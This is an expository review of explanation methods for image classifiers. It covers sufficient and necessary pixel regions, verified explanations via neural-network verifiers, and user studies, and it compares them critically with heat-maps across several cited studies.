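Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, replace the yes-or-no definitions with two distances. For a region S they minimise

α × |f(x) − f(S kept)| + (1 − α) × |f(S removed) − f(nothing kept)|

subject to a limit on the size of S. Here f(x) is the network's output for the image, and the other outputs are averages over many random fills. The first distance is small if S alone gives nearly the original output. The second is small if the image without S gives no more than an uninformative image would. Setting α to 1 asks only for sufficiency and setting it to 0 only for necessity.

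Suppose the bird network outputs 1 for "bird" and 0 otherwise, every fill gives 0, and α is 0.5. Patch 3 alone scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because patches 1 and 2 still give "bird" without it. Patches 1 and 3 together score 0, so they are the better choice if the size limit allows two patches.

For a ResNet-18 that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient regions marked one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region could easily think the network had missed the other bleeds.

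But "necessary" has an unusual meaning here. In one scan, masking the necessary region lowered the network's output to about 0.64, the same as for an average image. If the cut-off for reporting a bleed is 0.5, the network would still have reported one, so the region would not count as necessary under Kelly and Chockler's definition.

Which region counts as necessary also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. For a network that recognises smiles, the sufficient region was the mouth. When an image generator filled in a new mouth to suit the rest of the face, it kept drawing smiles, so the mouth wasn't necessary. The necessary region also included the dimples and eyes, and when all of it was replaced, about half of the generated faces no longer smiled. With a plain grey fill, the mouth might well have been necessary by itself.

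### Proving that the other pixels don't matter

Kelly and Chockler's definitions also allow a region to be tested against a set of fills, although their experiments used only one fill. If the set contains every possible image, the prediction must stay the same whatever values the pixels outside the region take. There are too many images to check this by running the network on each one, but a program called a verifier can sometimes prove it. In practice, researchers limit how far each pixel may change. A verified explanation is a set of pixels such that, if they keep their exact values, changing each of the others by up to ε cannot alter the class.

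VeriX, from 2023, finds such a set by trying to free one pixel at a time. Suppose a network sees three pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness of 0.8, and predicts "bird" whenever

4a + 2b + c − 4.2 > 0

The left side is the margin, which is 1.4 here. Let ε be 0.3. The table shows the lowest margin that the freed pixels could produce at each step.

| Order of testing | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Pixels that must stay fixed |
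| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, b, a | 1.1, free | 0.5, free | −0.7, fix | a |
| a, b, c | 0.2, free | −0.4, fix | −0.1, fix | b and c |

The order in which pixels are tested affects the size of the final set, so these methods rank the pixels and try to free the least influential ones first. Unlike DD-CAM's search through feature maps, this search always needs only one pass, because a freed pixel may keep its old value, so any change that breaks the prediction remains possible when more pixels are free. If every check by the verifier is conclusive, every pixel in the final set is needed.

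For a real network, the verifier calculates a range for every response from the ranges of the pixels. For example, a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2 gives an output between 0 and 2. These ranges are often too wide. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but calculating its range from the range of each term separately gives −2 to 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem into a case with the ReLU on and a case with it off, and calculates tighter limits in each. Every split can double the number of cases, so verifying a large network requires a time limit.

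### Larger networks and undecided pixels

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds this up with a program called FaVeX. It tests pixels in batches until that no longer helps, reuses case splits from earlier tests, and looks for a class-changing image close to the previous one that almost changed the class. The table gives the paper's results for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

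| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in the explanation | FaVeX | One pixel at a time, as in VeriX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 3-layer CNN | roughly 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 7-layer CNN | roughly 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 133 minutes |

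The last row is an average over only three images. Both CNNs had special training that makes them easier to verify, but the explanation still covers 58% of the picture.

Much of that size comes from the verifier's time limit, because under the usual definition a pixel stays in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time on it. For the 7-layer CNN, this gave 452 pixels after about four hours per image, and the verifier found no image that changed the predicted class. All 452 stayed in because the verifier ran out of time on them, so the count is almost no evidence of which pixels the network needs.

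De Palma and colleagues therefore count undecided pixels separately and let them vary in later tests. Of the 457 pixels in the table, about 249 were undecided, and for the other 207 or so the verifier found an image that the network classified differently. Separating the two groups is more informative, but it doesn't prove that each of the 207 is needed, since the undecided pixels were changing too. For example, in their small network with nine medical measurements as inputs, the eighth measurement was safe to vary under the usual definition but counted as decisive under the new one, because the undecided seventh measurement could now vary along with it.

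### What the range leaves unproved

A verified explanation may not be a sufficient region under masking. In the three-pixel example, fixing *a* guarantees "bird" as long as *b* and *c* change by at most 0.3. Masking *b* and *c* with zeros makes the margin 4 × 0.8 − 4.2 = −1, so the network no longer predicts "bird".

The same limit applies to the digits. With ε at 0.25, a white pixel can darken to 0.75 but can't turn black, so the proof doesn't cover erasing part of a stroke. For colour photographs the ranges were smaller still, from about 0.01 to 0.1. The proof also assumes that the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, so it doesn't cover slight noise across the whole picture. Unlike masking, which tries one drastic change, verification covers every combination of small changes to the remaining pixels.

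### A guarantee about the highlighted pixels

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which reverses the guarantee. The user names a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the wrong class. It then searches for the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can vary by ε without that class overtaking the right one, and highlights them. Each proof halves the search range, so a picture of 784 pixels needs only about ten proofs.

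On MNIST, ViTaX highlighted 121 pixels on average and took 12 seconds, while VeriX returned 472 and took 700 seconds. On traffic signs, ViTaX highlighted 31 pixels in 47 seconds, and VeriX returned 765 in 1,536 seconds. ViTaX's speed is impressive, but the pixel counts aren't comparable, because VeriX returns the pixels that must stay fixed to preserve the prediction, while ViTaX returns the ones that may change.

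Wang and colleagues treat a smaller highlighted set as better, which seems wrong for this guarantee, since a smaller set means fewer pixels are proved safe to vary. On one small network, an exact verifier gave 130 pixels and a less precise one gave 111. The second result looks more focused only because the less precise verifier could prove fewer pixels safe. The guarantee also covers only the class the user named, so a third class could still score highest.

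ViTaX also handled a ResNet with about 694,000 parameters in just over a minute per image. For the larger networks it used a different verifier, CP-Star, which comes from research on *probabilistic* robustness, so those guarantees may not be strict proofs.

### Symbolic execution and a figure of 100%

Symbolic execution analyses software by running a program on symbols instead of numbers and recording the formula that each path through the program computes. *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to image classifiers by treating the network as a program in which every ReLU is a branch.

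For example, let a network compute

score = 3 × ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

for an image with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the formula for this path is 6a − 3b, and the score is 4.5. The formula is exact for every image that takes the same path. But its coefficients, 6 and −3, are simply the gradient, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives the gradient-times-input map. If we mask *a* with zero, the image takes the other path. The old formula would give −1.5, while the true score is 0.5. An exact formula for one path therefore doesn't reveal what happens when part of the image is missing.

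A 2024 poster, *A Pixel-Level Explainable Approach of Convolutional Neural Networks and Its Application*, uses "guided" symbolic execution to explain the CNNs that the PyTorch team publishes. It calls the method 100% accurate at finding the pixels behind a classification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeat the figure in a 2025 journal article, *An accurate pixel-Level explainable approach for CNNs and its application*.

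Neither abstract defines this accuracy. It might mean that the formula always reproduces the network's output, which is true of any correct symbolic execution, or that the network always repeats its prediction when it is given only the selected pixels. Any search that runs the network on a region before accepting it would also score 100% on the second measure, however many unnecessary pixels the region contained. The accuracy can't be the share of pixels correctly identified, because there is no independent record of which pixels a trained CNN used.

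## Whether critical regions are clearer or more reliable than heat-maps

Running the network on a region shows whether the region is sufficient for the prediction, but not whether people learn more from it than from a heat-map. Shitole, Li and colleagues tested this in *One Explanation is Not Enough* by giving people several sufficient regions of the same photograph, linked in a "structured attention graph".

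### Linked regions against heat-maps

The graph starts with up to three sufficient regions that share as few patches as possible. Copies of each region with one patch removed appear beneath it, then copies with two removed, and so on, all labelled with the network's confidence. A branch ends once the confidence falls below 40%. In one example, a VGG network classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence along the coast. The network's confidence was more than 83% for the fence and its reflection together and 52% for the fence alone, so the graph shows that the reflection also counted as evidence.

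The study divided sixty engineering students into three groups. For each of ten photographs, the students chose which of two masked versions the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without help, and then with a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from the mask optimiser I-GOS, depending on their group. The average score was 8.6 out of 10 with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, while guessing would give 5. Students with the graph were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, whereas students with heat-maps were about equally sure of both.

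This is a very large difference, and nobody could get the answers right just by recognising the object. But the task suits the graph, because the students had to judge the network's confidence in a masked photograph, and the graph is a collection of masked photographs labelled with that confidence. They could also click an option to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with the photograph they were judging. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same university, adds that the test used images with several sufficient regions, which is where a single map is weakest.

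A follow-up with 40 new participants removed one feature at a time. One group got the graph without the clicking, and the other got only the sufficient regions at the top, with the clicking. Both groups scored significantly lower than people with the full graph. People with the graph but no clicking still scored significantly higher than people with either heat-map, but Shitole and colleagues don't report that comparison for the regions alone. Showing the regions alone is closest to the proposal to replace a heat-map with a critical region, so the score of 8.6 is evidence for the graph and only indirectly for the proposal.

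*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the graph also takes 70% longer to read than heat-maps. With an earlier design that lacked the highlighting, people took 140% longer than with no explanation, and their answers didn't improve. Adding the highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the interface.

### Enough for the network, meaningless to people

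The regions in that study were large patches, in which people can often recognise a wing or a wheel. A search over single pixels tends to return scattered dots. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that their search ranked highest for a given network, then tested how well networks and people could classify CIFAR-10 pictures from those dots.

| | Whole pictures | 5% of the pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
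| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% |

The networks had trained only on whole pictures, yet on average they were slightly more confident about the dots than about the whole pictures. The figure for people on the dots comes from four participants and 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. People classified 40.0% of the pictures correctly when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half, compared with 10% for guessing.

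Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases when pixels that mean nothing to people give a network strong evidence for a class. The extent of overinterpretation varies between networks. On ImageNet, keeping only 10% of the pixels lowered an Inception v3's accuracy from 77.2% to 73.9%, but a ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 45.1%.

The dots are also specific to one network. One ResNet18 scored 94.8% on its own subsets, but a second ResNet18 with different random starting weights scored only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. A region that correctly explains one network can therefore be almost useless for understanding another with the same design and similar accuracy.

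A faithful region can be meaningless to people because training rewards only correct labels. Any pattern that occurs with a label in the training pictures helps the network predict that label, whether or not it matches a part that people have a name for. A region that shows such patterns will look as strange as a faithful heat-map of them. Carter and colleagues warn that methods favouring sensible-looking regions may mislead users into thinking the network works as intended.

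It is less clear that the dots show what a network uses in an ordinary picture. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out that finely detailed masks tend to be adversarial, meaning that they change the output by exploiting the network's unpredictable behaviour on unnatural images. Carter and colleagues reply that the pixels they keep are unaltered and that new networks can learn from them. But a picture that is 95% blank is also unnatural, and the new networks may have learned partly from the positions of the dots.

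One of their own results gives that suspicion mixed support. A new ResNet20 trained only on the selected dots classified 21.0% of whole pictures correctly, while one trained on random dots classified 38.7% correctly. The ResNet18 figures were 20.9% and 26.1%. None of these networks had trained on whole pictures, but if the selected dots held better visual evidence, one would expect training on them to give higher accuracy. It did for VGG16, which scored 41.6% with the selected dots and 25.7% with random ones.

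The sufficient regions grew when Carter and colleagues randomly blanked a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. A ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on clean pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. Averaging several networks also enlarged the regions. Carter and colleagues count this as progress because people classify larger regions better, though a larger region isn't necessarily more meaningful.

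### What legibility costs

The simplest way to get a readable region is to search over larger pieces, such as the patches of a 7-by-7 grid, which are each 32 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 photograph. If the evidence is a small beak, the region will also include whatever surrounds the beak, and the viewer can't tell which part of the patch mattered. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found that regions from the grid averaged about 14% of the image, compared with about 8% for their own tool, MULTEX, which has no fixed grid. But larger pieces also help faithfulness, because they give the search fewer chances to find an adversarial mask.

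Requiring a connected region has a similar drawback. Suppose a network needs only the first and last of seven patches in a row. The minimal sufficient region is those two patches, but the smallest connected region containing them is all seven, including five that contribute nothing. A viewer would probably take the whole strip for evidence.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, go further by naming the pieces. They find sufficient sets of superpixels, match each superpixel to a labelled part in a similar photograph, and combine the results into rules such as "head, wing and beak are enough". These rules are much easier to read than dots, and one rule can cover many photographs. But the matching gave the right label only 84% of the time on average, over 158 categories. Rathore and Tadepalli also deliberately leave the background,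 which they consider uninformative, out of rules about how parts relate to one another, so in those rules a network that recognised a bird by its branch would appear to rely only on the bird.

### How many regions are there?

Shitole and colleagues found a sufficient region within a fifth of the image area for about 80% of ImageNet photographs. They also counted how many non-overlapping regions of this kind each photograph had, but their two counts don't match. One table gives a mean of 1.87, with two as the most common number. In another, 79% of photographs have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four. For the mean to be 1.87, the remaining 3% would need more than 20 regions each, which the reported variance of 1.01 rules out.

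The retrospective reports that about 30% of images have more than one region if two regions may share a patch, which agrees with the 31% given for that case in the second table. These figures better support the claim that many photographs have several sufficient regions than the claim that the typical photograph has two.

In a separate count, Chockler and colleagues ran both tools on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 and allowed no overlap. The percentages here come from their counts.

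| Search and requirement | One region | Two | Three or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, 90% of the original confidence | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| MULTEX, same class and 90% of the confidence | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| MULTEX, same class only | 8% | 18% | 74% |

The last two rows come from the same tool, network and photographs, yet the share of photographs with a single region falls from about half to a twelfth when the confidence requirement is dropped. The number of regions therefore depends partly on how a region is defined. It also matters how patches are hidden, since Shitole and colleagues found a sufficient region of a given size in more photographs when they blurred the hidden patches than when they blacked them out.

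Chockler and colleagues also object to defining sufficiency by confidence alone. If a network gives "fox" a probability of 0.3, a region that gives "fox" 0.28 and "dog" 0.5 passes the 90% test, although the network's top prediction is now "dog". On ImageNet, 6% of the beam-search regions they checked had this fault.

In principle, a picture can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that answers "green" whenever at least half of the picture is green. If the picture is divided into 49 patches and the threshold is 24 green patches, an entirely green picture has about 63 trillion such regions. That is too many to show, and showing only one would be misleading, even though the classifier's rule can be explained in one sentence.

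Showing a user several regions can reveal a fault that a single region would hide. In a photograph that a ResNet50 classified as "tennis racket", MULTEX found two sufficient regions that included part of the racket and a third that showed the player's shorts. The shorts gave a slightly higher confidence (0.25) than either of the other regions (about 0.23).

The number of regions may also indicate whether a prediction is right. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, counted non-overlapping regions for a ResNet-101 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The network was right 53.8% of the time when they found one region, 80.8% with two and 93.7% with ten or more. Some of this trend may reflect confidence, since a prediction with a wide margin will usually stay the same when more of the image is masked. In a photograph of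 an Egyptian cat they found six regions, including an ear, an eye with the facial stripes, and the striped body. They conclude that one heat-map is probably not enough to explain such a prediction.

### Other networks, other regions

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient region covered about 5% of the image for the largest networks in the ConvNext (CNN) and EVA (transformer) families, about 14% for ResNets, and 23% to 25% for Inception networks.

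The regions were also in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For the best network of each family, the coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical regions. It was low partly because the regions differed in size. If a region covering 5.4% of the image lay entirely inside one covering 23%, the coefficient would still be only 0.38.

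Kelly and colleagues suggest that a small region might mean that a network needs little evidence, or that it copes well with mostly blank images. They also suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because it used only one kind of fill.

The size of a region is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. In this comparison, wrong predictions had slightly larger regions, by an estimated 2.6% after adjusting for differences between networks. Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where correct predictions had larger regions at every confidence threshold. The two studies used different images and definitions, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general rule.

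Critical regions also share a weakness with heat-maps, because they show where the evidence is but not how the network interpreted it. In one photograph of a living room, a ConvNext and an EVA network had very similar sufficient regions, but the ConvNext predicted "television" and the EVA predicted "home theater". Kelly and colleagues leave open whether such regions are good explanations for people.

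### Unfamiliar photographs

The searches also do worse on photographs unlike the training data. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested the greedy selection method from *Less Is More* on a bird dataset and three unfamiliar sets. The table gives insertion areas, where higher is better. The heat-maps come from HSIC-Attribution, which the greedy searches also use as their starting point.

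| Photographs | Heat-map alone | Greedy selection | Greedy selection, modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar birds | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| Birds from another collection | 0.372 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Familiar birds, distorted | 0.142 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.349 |

Greedy selection lost between 28% and 57% of its score on the unfamiliar sets, but the heat-map lost more. The advantage seems to come largely from dividing the photograph into superpixels. With a plain grid, greedy selection scored 0.130 on the objects, barely more than the heat-map.

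The modified version replaces the part of the score that measures the network's certainty. The new part adds noise to the network's weights several times and favours pieces for which the network's gradients stay close to those for the training data. This helps on every set but recovers only a small part of the loss.

The fall in insertion may reflect the network's lower confidence rather than worse regions. A network is usually less confident about unfamiliar photographs, and the insertion curve can't rise far if confidence is low even for the whole photograph. Low confidence would also lower the deletion area, which counts as an improvement, and the deletion areas for greedy selection did fall on all three unfamiliar sets. Gupta and colleagues would need to divide the scores by the confidence in the whole photograph to separate the effect of low confidence from the quality of the regions.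 It is also unclear what a good explanation would be for the objects, since if the network can predict only bird species, no prediction for a sweet pepper is correct.

### Enough alone, or used in the whole picture?

Even a perfect search may return a region that is enough for the prediction on its own but that the network does not use when given the whole photograph. Suppose network A adds up the evidence from a dog's ear and muzzle, and either is enough for "dog". Network B uses the ear only when there is no muzzle. Both networks predict "dog" from the ear alone, the muzzle alone or the two together, and neither does when both are masked. Any search based on the predicted class would therefore return the ear as a sufficient region for both networks, even though B does not use it when the whole photograph is visible.

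Real photographs show the same ambiguity. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* includes a photograph of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch from the full photograph hardly lowered the network's confidence. The network may have used the patch along with other evidence, or it may have relied on the patch only when the rest of the photograph was hidden.

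A stricter definition partly fixes this. It requires a region to keep the class under all the maskings in question, not just when everything else is hidden. Kelly and Chockler prove that any such region must overlap every necessary region. The stricter definition still doesn't distinguish A from B, because {ear} meets it in both.

The edge of a region can also be arbitrary. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) remove patches from a sufficient region one at a time and check whether the network's confidence falls sharply or gradually. If removing one patch lowers it from 0.90 to 0.10, the network needs the patches together. If it falls only to 0.85, whether the patch counts as part of the region depends mainly on where the researcher set the threshold.

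Knowing what a network can do may be enough to find shortcuts. The Oregon State researchers made heat-maps for a CNN that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some of the maps highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. They then blurred everything except the character, and the network still predicted COVID-19 for some patients. That is a fault whether or not the character determined the prediction for any particular full X-ray. When they removed such characters from the data, the networks generalised significantly better.
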